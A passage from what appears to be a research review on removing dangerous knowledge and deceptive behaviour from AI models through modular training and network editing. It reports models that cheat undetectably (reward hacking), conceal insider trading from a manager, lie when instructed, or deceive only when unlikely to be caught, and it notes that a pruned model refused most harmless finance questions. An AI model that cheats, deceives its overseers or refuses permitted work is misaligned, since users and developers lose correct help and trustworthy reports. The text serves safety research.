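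No classifier catches every virology text, and with filtering, the core learns from any that the classifier misses. Routing seems to work better than filtering when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabeled, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. For unlabeled text, they kept all of GRAM's modules on and trained the whole network.

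The likely reason is an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labeled text first builds useful features in the designated module. Those features then help predict similar unlabeled text, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less about the subject.

A network with two weights shows how this works. Suppose the right output on virology text is 1 and the network outputs $a+b$, where $a$ is in the virology module and $b$ is in the core. With squared error, gradient descent moves $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, in proportion to the remaining error, $1-a-b$. If labeled text has already raised $a$ to 0.9, the remaining error is only 0.1, so training on unlabeled text raises $a$ and $b$ by 0.05 each. Deleting the module leaves 0.05 in the core. If the developer had filtered out the labeled text instead, the unlabeled text would have raised $b$ to 1.

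The example also shows why the module has to be on when the network trains on unlabeled text. An older method, DEMix, sends each text through only one specialized block, so unlabeled text goes through the general block, which has to learn all of it. In Cloud and colleagues' tests on children's stories, DEMix failed at removal unless every relevant story had a label.

Several experiments fit this explanation. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one position in the residual stream, tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learns about the forget set outside the module. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the forget set, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish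 about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. This share was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues also checked which weights unlabeled text would change in a trained model. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights, relative to their size, than English text did. In the other weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, so this measurement doesn't explain why those weights learned so little Spanish. They still consider absorption a possible explanation that needs direct testing.

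In these experiments, labels were missing at random, but real classifiers miss particular kinds of text. If a classifier recognized virology only in English, the module's features might not help much with papers in Chinese, and the core would learn from those papers instead. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

### A removable part for every source

Reserving separate neurons for each subject works for four subjects but not for millions of individual documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) lets documents share neurons instead. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, every MLP block had 500 neurons that were always on and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Each article switched on 100 sinks, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. The method didn't restrict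 gradients, and every article trained both the always-on neurons and the sinks it switched on.

Facts found in only one article tend to be stored in that article's sink neurons. The always-on neurons are also updated on every other article, and those updates interfere with the fact. Each sink neuron is on for only one article in 80, so it gets far less interference. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which leaves little error for training the always-on neurons on it. This resembles absorption, but the sinks' advantage comes from less interference rather than from earlier labeled examples.

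To unlearn an article, the developer switches off its sinks. Ghosal and colleagues switched on the most similar article's sinks instead and compared the result with a model retrained without the target article. The two matched well, both lacking facts found only in the target article and retaining those that other articles also contained. Ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. In another model, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With the books' sinks off, the model relearned them about as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them, while fine-tuning undid an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps.

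However, switching the sinks off leaves the knowledge in the weights. Anyone who has the weights and the rule for choosing sinks can switch them back on, so a company that publishes its model would have to zero the sink neurons permanently. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option, but their experiments only switch sinks off. Zeroing would also damage the sinks of other articles, because each sink neuron is shared by about 75,000 articles. Removing one article would zero 1 in 80 sink neurons, and removing 80 would zero about 63% of them. The method looks better suited to a company that keeps its weights private, or to models with fewer sources and more neurons for each.

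### Separating the content within an example

All of these methods assign a whole text or token to one part of the network, but a dangerous example can also contain harmless content. A photograph of a rifle on a beach also shows how sunlight falls on sand. *Pristine Models* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in image generators, which learn from captioned pictures. It splits the caption "a dark assault rifle resting on sand" into two parts. "An assault rifle" goes to a removable branch of the attention layers, and "a dark object resting on sand" goes to a shared branch. A third branch learns the identities of permitted objects.

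In their main test, dogs were the permitted classes and everything else in ImageNet was forbidden. With the removable branch detached, the generator produced the requested dog 91% of the time and a requested forbidden object almost never. They combined the two results into a balanced accuracy,

$$\frac{2a(1-u)}{a+(1-u)}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on permitted classes and $u$ the accuracy on forbidden ones. Their generator scored 0.95. A version modeled on GRAM, with a removable MLP module and no splitting of captions, scored 0.91.

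Sundara Rajan and colleagues conclude that "unsafe knowledge is poorly isolated without explicit factorization control". That seems too strong for these results. The GRAM-like version produced forbidden objects only 1% of the time, and its score was lower mostly because it was less accurate on dogs (85%). So splitting the captions mainly helped the model keep useful knowledge. Swapping out the entire attention layer for forbidden images, with no shared branch, did much more harm, reducing accuracy on dogs to 44%.

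The method also worked on a larger and messier collection of 12 million captioned images, about 38% of which contained something from a list of restricted categories. An ordinary model produced restricted content on 29.1% of prompts for it, compared with 1.6% for a model trained with the method and 0.1% for a model trained only on permitted images. The method removed restricted content slightly less completely than filtering did, but image quality was better. A virology paper would be harder to divide this way, because the harmless biology and the dangerous steps are often in the same sentence.

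### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models already look modular. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, in place of one large one. A router gives each expert $i$ a probability $p_i$ for the current token, and the layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}p_i\,E_i(x)$$

A model can have 128 experts and use only eight of them on each token, which saves computation. A developer might hope that some experts handle biology and others code.

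Experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model usually don't specialize by subject. The router chooses experts separately for each token, and sorting tokens by grammar lowers the loss just as well as sorting them by subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) found in *EMO* that experts in an ordinary model tend to specialize in things like prepositions, definite articles and proper names. A biology paper contains all of these, so it uses most of the experts. Training also penalizes uneven use of experts. Developers often compute this penalty over only a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens to spread across even more experts.

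During training, EMO averages the router's probabilities over each document, selects the $d$ experts with the highest averages, and makes every token in the document choose from that pool. Documents are mostly about one subject, so experts that often process the same documents come to specialize in the same subjects, without anyone having to label the data. EMO picks a new random $d$ for each document, which makes the model usable with pools of different sizes. It applies the penalty for uneven expert use across many documents at once.

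Wang and colleagues trained EMO and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on a trillion tokens each. Both have 14 billion parameters and use about 1 billion per token. The full models were about equally good at MMLU (42.8% for EMO and 42.4% for the ordinary model), though EMO was slightly worse on several other tests. The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, such as physics or history, and tested the model on that subject:

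| Experts kept | Loss in EMO | Loss in the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 point | 10 points |
| 12.5% | 3 points | 15 points |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point loss leaves the ordinary model with almost none of its knowledge. In EMO, tokens also group by topic, such as health or US politics, instead of by part of speech.

This is good evidence that a small set of EMO's experts is enough for a subject, but not that the other experts lack the same ability. If an eighth of the experts can answer biology questions nearly as well as the full model, another eighth might be able to answer many of them too. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts for risky subjects as a future use of EMO. They also made a first attempt at replacing experts, in which they fine-tuned 32 separately and put them back among the other 96. The combined model did better than the original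 but worse than the 32 experts alone.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Companies already have large models that contain dangerous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes REX, a method for moving that knowledge into removable experts in an existing mixture-of-experts model. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text activates much more than general text does, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text uses and changes only the old ones, so any hazardous knowledge in the old experts should fade. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

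The table gives results for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters. The fine-tuning was ordinary instruction training on 250 million tokens, with life-science material left out.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
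| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| As above, but with the new experts attached during fine-tuning and deleted afterward | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the new experts removes only about a third of the model's above-chance hazardous knowledge. The rest remains in the old experts and the shared weights, so RMU has to suppress it. Routing works better when the knowledge has never been stored outside the experts that are later deleted.

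The paper's main claim about durability is based on the last row, where only about a fifth of the lost accuracy returned. In that row, the developer fine-tunes the model before release, with the new experts in place to take up anything hazardous. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so their case is closer to the row above, where about 60% of the lost accuracy returned even though the training data contained no biology. That is still less than the roughly 89% that returned with RMU alone. REX therefore helps a company keep its own later training from restoring the knowledge, but it gives a published model much less protection.

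### Subjects are easier to label than dispositions

EMO needs no labels because it only groups similar documents, but every method that puts a chosen target in a removable part needs someone to identify at least some examples of that target in advance. This is feasible for a subject like virology, because a classifier can recognize most virology papers and absorption may handle many of those it misses.

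Routing can also work for a behavior that leaves visible traces. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by cheating. They added two sets of neurons to a language model, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flagged an attempt as cheating, only the set to be deleted learned from it. Both sets learned from all other attempts.

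One of Ward and colleagues' tasks was an arithmetic puzzle with three ways to cheat, only one of which the monitor could detect. When they only penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but used an undetectable one about 26% of the time. With routing, the full model used the detectable trick in up to 38% of attempts, but it hardly cheated after they deleted the second set of neurons. A model trained without routing still cheated about 22% of the time after they deleted the same neurons. The routed model was also trained on a separate task where cheating was impossible, with only the first set of neurons active, so a developer needs some training material known to be free of cheating.

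It is less clear what a developer would flag for a disposition such as deceptiveness. A false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model represents internally, and a monitor that reads only the text can't observe that. A model that deceives only when it expects not to be caught may also produce no flagged examples during training, which would leave the designated part with nothing to learn from. If developers instead routed every text about deception, the designated part would also learn from detective novels and fraud warnings, and deleting it could make the model worse at recognizing when somebody is trying to deceive its users.

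## Removing deception by editing the network

A developer could take a finished model, find whatever makes it deceive, and delete that, instead of confining deceptiveness to a removable part during training. If this worked, developers would not have to predict every situation in which a model might lie. As with deleting knowledge, developers would have to be able to find the part responsible, the part would have to do little else, and deleting it would have to remove all of the deceptiveness and keep it from returning.

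### Three meanings of deception

A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia has made a false statement, but it may just be mistaken. If it represents the capital as Canberra and answers "Sydney" because the listener will believe it, it intends to mislead. If it misleads people in many situations, whenever doing so would help it reach a goal, it has a lasting disposition to deceive. The safety plan is meant to remove this disposition, but most experiments measure false statements.

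In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gives the example of a system whose output depends on two coin flips. The first determines whether it writes that it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will trade and hide it. This output is deceptive, but nothing in the system chose concealment for its effect on the user, so there is no deceptive mechanism to remove.

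Chance also affects what language models say, because they usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute. Shkolnikov showed two open models, Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Qwen 3.6 (27 billion), a factual record and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The sampling settings often ruled out the false answer entirely. Where they didn't, about one sampled answer in five was false, and this happened even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability. The remedy for such errors is to change the sampling settings rather than the network.

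To find evidence of intent, an experimenter has to vary what a lie could achieve. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the model played a trader who had used a secret tip and was asked whether it had received any non-public information. The trader's manager, Amy, either already knew about the tip or didn't. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she didn't know. Amy's knowledge shouldn't matter if a false answer were only a mistake, so these models do respond to whether a lie could mislead anyone. However, the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positively worded questions, and 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones.

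This is still not evidence of a lasting disposition, because the prompt supplied the role and the scenario.

### Attention heads for lying on request

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for the parts that Llama 3.1 8B needs when someone tells it to lie. They asked simple factual questions with and without an instruction to answer falsely, and defined

$$P(\text{lying})=1-P(\text{truth}\mid\text{instruction to lie})$$

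Without the instruction to lie, the same quantity is the rate of honest mistakes, which the paper calls hallucination. The experiments used questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when answering honestly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie.

They then zeroed the attention head whose removal reduced lying the most, kept it off, and repeated the search. With 12 of the model's 1,024 heads off, the rate of lying fell to the rate of honest mistakes. The effect also appeared in longer answers. When asked for a made-up account of who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, while the model with 20 heads off described the founder of Amazon.

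This is good evidence that a few heads are necessary for lying on request. But these heads may only carry the instruction to lie. Chat models process a few formatting tokens just before they answer, and Huan and colleagues found that around layers 11 and 12 these tokens attend to words such as "lie" in the prompt. Blocking that attention disrupted the lying. Without information from the word "lie", a model will answer the question normally. If a model deceived someone without being told to, the prompt would contain no such instruction to block. A useful control would be to give the ablated model some other unusual instruction, such as naming a country's second-largest city instead of its capital. If it ignored that too, the heads would not be specific to lying.

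Huan and colleagues also don't report how the ablation affected the model's general knowledge. They measured this only for steering, a different method that adds a direction associated with honesty to the model's activity. Steering raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the model was told to lie, and lowered its MMLU score from 61.3% to just under 60%.

### Heads that work in more than one setting

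In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) avoided the problem of instructions by never asking the models to deceive. They put four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, in five situations where deception was advantageous: a bluffing card game, guiding someone through a maze, giving financial advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. The rules of each situation determined what counted as deceptive. In the card game, for example, a move was deceptive if the cards played face down didn't match the model's claim about them.

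To find when a model commits itself to deceiving, they cut its reasoning off after sentence $k$, let the model finish it 50 times, and recorded the share of deceptive outcomes, $p_k$. A sentence marked a commitment if

$$\Delta_k=p_k-p_{k-1}>0.3$$

If 10 of the 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 35 are deceptive after it, then $\Delta_k$ is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

They next replaced the activity of attention heads on the deceptive sentence with their activity on an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They ranked the heads by attribution patching and kept the smallest set whose replacement at least halved the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. They chose these heads using only the card game, then tested the same set in the other four situations (three for the smaller Qwen model). The table shows how much the probability fell in those situations.

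| Model | Heads chosen | Honest activity in chosen heads | Honest activity in random heads | Unrelated deceptive activity in chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% |

This is the best evidence that part of the network involved in deception can be located. Heads chosen using a card game also affect deception when the model is selling cars, and random heads affect it much less. The last column shows a stricter control, which swapped in activity from deceptive sentences in other situations. In the two Qwen models, this had less than half the effect of swapping in honest activity, so the content of the activity mattered. In GPT-OSS-20B it had nearly the same effect, so most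 of the drop there seems to come from disturbing the heads, regardless of what is swapped in.

However, the table measures the probability of one exact sentence, and a model can deceive with a different one. Merrill and Srivastava found a more modest effect when they measured behavior in the smaller Qwen model. Pushing the chosen heads in an honest direction for 50 tokens, starting just before the commitment, reduced the share of deceptive outcomes from 63.0% to 51.9%. They point out that the model could commit itself again after the push ended, so longer steering might do more.

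The method also covers only part of the deception. It tests the heads at the sharp jump that marks a commitment, and only 16% to 58% of the deceptive traces, depending on the model, contained a detected commitment. Some of the behavior may not be deception, since every move off the shortest path in the maze counted as deceptive, even if the model made it by mistake.

Swapping a head's activity is also different from removing the head. A swap needs an honest continuation to copy from, which a deployed model doesn't have. Han and colleagues found that swapping misleading activity into neurons did several times more damage than averaging or zeroing them, so deleting the heads Merrill and Srivastava studied might have much less effect than the table suggests.

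### Features for keeping a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for units smaller than attention heads. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret string of characters, told it to keep the string hidden, and then asked for it. They counted a response as deceptive if the model didn't reveal the string. They used transcoders to trace which features led to the answer, and collected 112 that could change it.

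They then steered the ten features that were active on the most prompts. To suppress a feature with activation $x$, they replaced it with

$$x-5x=-4x$$

The model now revealed the string on every prompt where it had previously kept it secret. Two features, labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "obscuring information", were together enough to produce this result, while other pairs from the top ten succeeded 45.8% of the time on average.

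Removing a feature would set it to zero, but this formula pushes it far past zero in the opposite direction. The result therefore doesn't show that the model needs these features to keep a secret. Steering the ten features upward made the model hide the string on 21% of the prompts where it had been revealing it, but reveal it on half of those where it had been hiding it. Lim and colleagues drew all their control groups from the same list of 112 features, so they didn't compare the ten with features unrelated to secrecy.

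The larger problem is deciding which behavior to target. A model that withholds a password on its operator's instructions is behaving well, and a developer would want to keep that ability. This kind of secrecy may share features with harmful concealment. If so, suppressing those features would make the model less deceptive but also worse at protecting private information.

### Deception that returns after each removal

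Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tested whether deception stays removed. The experiment used DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4. Sparse autoencoders in two layers supplied the features, each of which got a score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{highest activation on false statements}}{\text{mean activation on true statements}+\epsilon}$$

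where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Kapelko deleted up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, fine-tuned the model on the false statements, searched for deception features again in the retrained model, and repeated this for ten cycles.

Deception scores fell sharply after every deletion but recovered within a few passes through the fine-tuning data. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its general abilities.

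The evidence for this is weak. Fine-tuning on false statements teaches the model to produce false statements, so the recovery doesn't show that anything survived the deletion. Most of the rise in perplexity came during fine-tuning, which might have caused it even without the deletions. Separating these explanations would take two controls, one that fine-tunes the model without deleting anything and one that deletes random features. Kapelko acknowledges that the second control is missing.

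The score is also flawed because dividing a maximum by an average favors features that rarely activate. A feature that reaches 10 on one in 1,000 statements, whether true or false, and is otherwise zero has an average of 0.01 on true statements. It therefore scores about 1,000, although it has no connection to falsehood. A feature that is always 10 on false statements and always 1 on true ones scores only 10. Many of the deleted features could have scored highly just because they were rare.

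DistilGPT-2 is also a poor subject for studying deception. The larger GPT-2 small scored below chance on Han and colleagues' tests of social reasoning, and a model that can't work out what people believe can hardly intend to mislead them. The experiment therefore concerns false statements rather than an intent or disposition to deceive. A bigger model might have more backup routes for deception, or it might keep deception more separate from its other abilities. In tests on harmful requests, separation increased with model size.

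### Weights shared by many kinds of harmful answer

The strongest result on removing a broad kind of misbehavior is not about deception. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that models use to answer harmful requests once an attack has got past their refusals. Setting a weight $w_i$ to zero changes the loss on a set of harmful answers by approximately

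$$\Delta L_i\approx -w_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

A large positive value means that removing the weight would make the model less likely to produce those answers. The researchers set the weights with the largest values to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary instructions. This removed only about one weight in 100,000 to 200,000.

Removing the selected weights greatly reduced harmful answers under most of the attacks the researchers tried, while removing random weights of similar sizes had no effect. Removing weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded requests that belonged to more than one category. Different kinds of harmful answer therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights. Some harmful answers remained after the removal. Under one strong combination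 of attacks, Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Training models to refuse seems to create much of this separation. When Orgad and colleagues let trivia scores fall by at most 5 points, pruning removed 92% of the measured harmfulness from the aligned version of Llama, but only 48% from the version without alignment training. In Qwen models, they couldn't separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, but could do so fairly cleanly at 14 and 32 billion. The same method failed to separate factual knowledge at any size they tried. Training models to be honest might make deception easier to cut out, as refusal training seems to do for harmful answers, but they didn't test this.

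The pruning also had side effects that barely showed up on the standard benchmarks. Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered almost all of these questions, but their answers often began with an apology. When asked whether requests were harmful, the pruned Llama misclassified 32% of harmless ones, up from 2%. A similar edit to remove deception might make a model refuse to write fiction, play poker or explain how a fraud works.

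After pruning, the models mostly kept their understanding of harm. When prevented from refusing, they could still explain why a request was dangerous, but somewhat less well. Fine-tuning them on 30 harmful examples restored much of their ability to produce harmful answers, though some of the new answers had the right format but no usable content. The pruning had evidently left the models' knowledge in place and removed something they needed to use it.

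Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Pruning certain weights beforehand reduced this spread, and weights found with one kind of bad advice often worked for another. This comes closer to removing a lasting disposition than any of the deception experiments. But pruning the weights for harmful answers had much less effect on emergent misalignment. Since one edit doesn't cover every kind of bad behavior, removing deception would probably require a separate search for the weights involved.

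### Whether deception has a part of its own

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a network may have no separate part that causes deception. In his story, developers train an AI out of every thought that looks deceptive, but it still deceives them by combining ways of thinking that are individually harmless. Deceiving people can help achieve a goal. This is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at discovering useful facts can discover it in many ways.

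A simple model of a car salesman makes the argument more concrete. The salesman chooses the statement $s$ with the best expected result:

$$s^*=\arg\max_s\sum_a P(a\mid\text{buyer hears }s)\,V(a)$$

Here $a$ is what the buyer does, $P$ is the salesman's model of the buyer, and $V$ is the value of each outcome to him. Suppose "the gearbox is fine" leads to a sale 80% of the time, and "the gearbox needs replacing" 20% of the time. The formula selects the first statement whether or not it is true. If the gearbox is fine, the salesman is honest, and if it is broken, he lies, but the calculation is the same. (A more careful salesman would also use what he knows about the gearbox, to avoid lies that a test drive would expose.)

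This formula has no term for deception that could be deleted. Deleting $P$ would stop the strategic lies, but the salesman could no longer predict how people will take what he says. Making him honest requires adding a term, such as a penalty for leaving the buyer with a false belief. If AI systems work like this, their honesty depends on a separate component, and they deceive when it is missing.

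The main reply is that this argument shows how a network could deceive without a deception module, but doesn't show that trained networks do. Language models learn from text in which many people lie, and developers then train them to be honest. Either kind of training could give a model a reusable switch between honest and dishonest behavior, even if both behaviors use the same planning and understanding of other people. Such a switch would explain why the same attention heads worked both in a card game and in selling cars.

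Shkolnikov's trading scenario also suggests that the models he tested didn't rely much on working out deception for themselves. One prompt gave the model a goal and circumstances in which concealment would help achieve it. Another added the tactic of attributing the trade to public analysis and not mentioning the source. This addition raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, and a large gap remained when the models could reason first. It should have made little difference if the models could easily derive the tactic from the goal. Models that plan better would presumably need less help, so this is weaker evidence about more capable systems.

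Both sides may be partly right, because lying could have its own trigger while sharing its other ingredients with other abilities. That would explain why editing a few heads can reduce lying without making a model incoherent. But removing the trigger leaves the planning, the knowledge of the truth and the ability to predict what people will believe. A model could then deceive by the salesman's route, which doesn't need the trigger. Further training could also build a new trigger. If a company removed the original and then trained the model to sell cars, the training would reward whatever sold cars, including lies.

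To test this, researchers could cut a suspected trigger, check that the model no longer lies in familiar situations, and then put it in an unfamiliar one where it would have to work out for itself that deception would be useful. If it deceived there without any retraining, planning alone would be enough to produce deception, and finding and cutting triggers could not remove it completely.

### What is left if the plan fails

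An edit that doesn't remove deception can still usefully suppress it in the settings where developers have tested the edit. A company that finds its sales assistant lying about gearboxes could use such an edit to reduce the lying while it looks for the cause, provided it doesn't treat good results in the tested settings as evidence that the assistant is honest in all the others.

Removing the underlying abilities that deception relies on would damage social reasoning. A model uses its understanding of false beliefs to deceive, but also to clear up misunderstandings, teach, and warn people about scams. Any test of a deception edit should therefore check how well the model can still do these other tasks, but none of the deception experiments above reports this.

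There is also no good way to confirm that a removal is complete. If a model deceives at rate $p$ and a developer runs $n$ independent tests, the chance of seeing no deception is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 tests find no deception, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 deceptions a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a model that deceives only when it is unlikely to be caught could pass any number of tests.

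Looking inside the network can't confirm that deception is gone either, because the self-repair that hides backup heads could also hide a backup route to deception. A relearning test is hard to interpret too. Any model trained on enough text to understand people has also been trained on text about people lying, so there is no model that never learned about deception to compare the edited one with.

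## Replacing the goal of an internal search

The formula that chose the car salesman's statements had a term for his goal, $V$, but none for deception. If an engineer could replace the value of each outcome to the salesman with its value to the buyer, the same planning and understanding of people would mostly produce honest advice. Some researchers hope to do this with AI systems by changing what the system plans for and leaving its ability to plan alone.

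### Wentworth's proposal

A search is a procedure that takes a goal and looks for a plan that achieves it, as a navigation app does with a destination. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued that training could produce a network that runs its own search with a learned goal, which it called a mesa-optimizer. That goal might differ from the one the developers intended. If a network is rewarded for reaching cheese that is always in the top-right corner of a maze, it could learn to seek the cheese or the corner, and it would behave the same way in training in either case. Getting the learned goal to match the intended one is the inner alignment problem, and choosing a goal that is safe to pursue is the outer alignment problem.

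In a 2022 post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed to solve inner alignment by editing the network, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, that an AI will form an internal concept of something developers would want it to aim at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). He also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network that can work toward many different goals. An engineer with very good tools for reading networks would then find the concept and the search, and rewire the search to aim at the concept.

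Wentworth writes that retargeting the search "completely and totally eliminates the inner alignment problem", because the engineer sets the goal directly. The outer alignment problem remains, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, so that a system with the wrong goal doesn't become dangerous before they correct it.

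Finding the two parts could be hard. A 2024 post, *the pointer resolution problem*, argues that a network's concepts of what people care about may exist but be very fuzzy. *Searching for Search* (2022) points out that researchers have little idea which algorithms networks learn, and that the range of possible search algorithms is much wider than the familiar examples suggest.

### A goal in a slot

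Calling a search "retargetable" also assumes that its goal is stored in a slot that the search reads whenever it uses the goal. The goal can then be replaced by changing what is in the slot, and the rest of the system will use the new goal just as it used the old one. A system can reach its goal reliably without having such a slot, but then its goal can't be replaced in this way.

Suppose a delivery van drives along a straight road with six junctions, numbered 1 to 6 from west to east and a kilometer apart. In training, every delivery goes to the harbor at junction 6. One route planner stores the destination as a number, $d$. At junction $x$, it drives to whichever neighboring junction $n$ minimizes

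$$\ell(x,n)+D(n,d)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the road to $n$ and $D$ is the distance from there to the destination, which the planner works out from its map. At junction 4, going east costs 1 + 1 = 2 and going west costs 1 + 3 = 4, so the van goes east. If an engineer changes $d$ to 2, where there is a hospital, going east costs 4 and going west costs 2. The van turns around, and it will find the hospital from any junction on the road.

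Another planner has learned only what its deliveries required, which is to drive east at every junction and park at junction 6. An engineer who inspects it will also find a stored 6, and changing that number changes where the van parks. If the engineer changes it to 2, a van that starts at junction 1 drives one kilometer and parks at the hospital, and a van that starts at junction 2 is already there. A van that starts at any of the other four junctions never reaches the hospital, because the planner drives east regardless of the stored number. A test that started only from junction 1 would not distinguish the two planners.

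### Whether trained systems would have such a slot

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the idea was a useful baseline, but thought that the systems we care about probably wouldn't contain a retargetable search. Expecting one assumes something very specific about how intelligence works, and search is slow. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't examine $10^{100}$ plans. It might examine ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work goes into coming up with those plans, and a new goal might change little. If the salesman only thinks of ten sales pitches, a kinder goal will make him choose the kindest one, but he still won't think of recommending a rival's car.

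Wentworth replied that a search doesn't have to try every option. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses a heuristic (a quick estimate of the remaining distance) to decide which places to examine first. Shah answered that the engineer would then have to change the heuristic as well as the goal.

Suppose the van's planner uses A* with stored estimates of the distance to junction 6, and the engineer changes the destination to junction 2 without updating the estimates. A* ranks each junction by the distance traveled so far plus the estimated distance remaining. Starting from junction 4, it gives junction 5 a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and junction 3 a score of 1 + 3 = 4, so it examines junctions 5 and 6 before 3 and 2. It will eventually find a route to junction 2, but not if it has time to examine only two junctions. With estimates for the new destination, it would have examined 3 and 2 first.

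Wentworth answers that good heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, an idea he developed in a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). One general way to produce heuristics is to ignore most of a problem's constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, a useful guide for many start and end points. A busy person planning a trip to the grocery store looks for free time before considering other constraints, and the same rule works for planning a meeting or a vacation.

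He also argues that training should favor a general search. A search can be much more compact than a long list of memorized responses, and he thinks training favors compact solutions. A search also benefits from calling itself on smaller problems. A planner looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, but only if it accepts different destinations.

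Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the follow-up post, found the point about heuristics persuasive but wrote that the argument from smaller problems applies only to recurrent networks, which can run the same weights again. A transformer would need a separate copy of the search at each depth where it used one, as it does for repeated multiplication, and an engineer would have to retarget every copy. (This is less of a problem when a model reasons in writing, since it reuses all its weights for each new token.)

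Shah suspected that he and Wentworth were imagining different systems. Some systems might call a search as a subroutine, with another part choosing what to search for, as a person decides to find a grocery store and then a parking space. Changing the goal of one call would achieve little, since the rest of the system would soon set another. Another system might be a search from end to end, with one permanent goal. Shah saw no reason why gradient descent wouldn't fill that system with shortcuts for that goal.

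Wentworth had the subroutine in mind. He proposed retargeting only the "outermost call", which pursues the overall goal and hands smaller problems to the other calls. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way and saw no very strong reason why the plan would fail in such a system. But he expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training, with search playing only a minor role.

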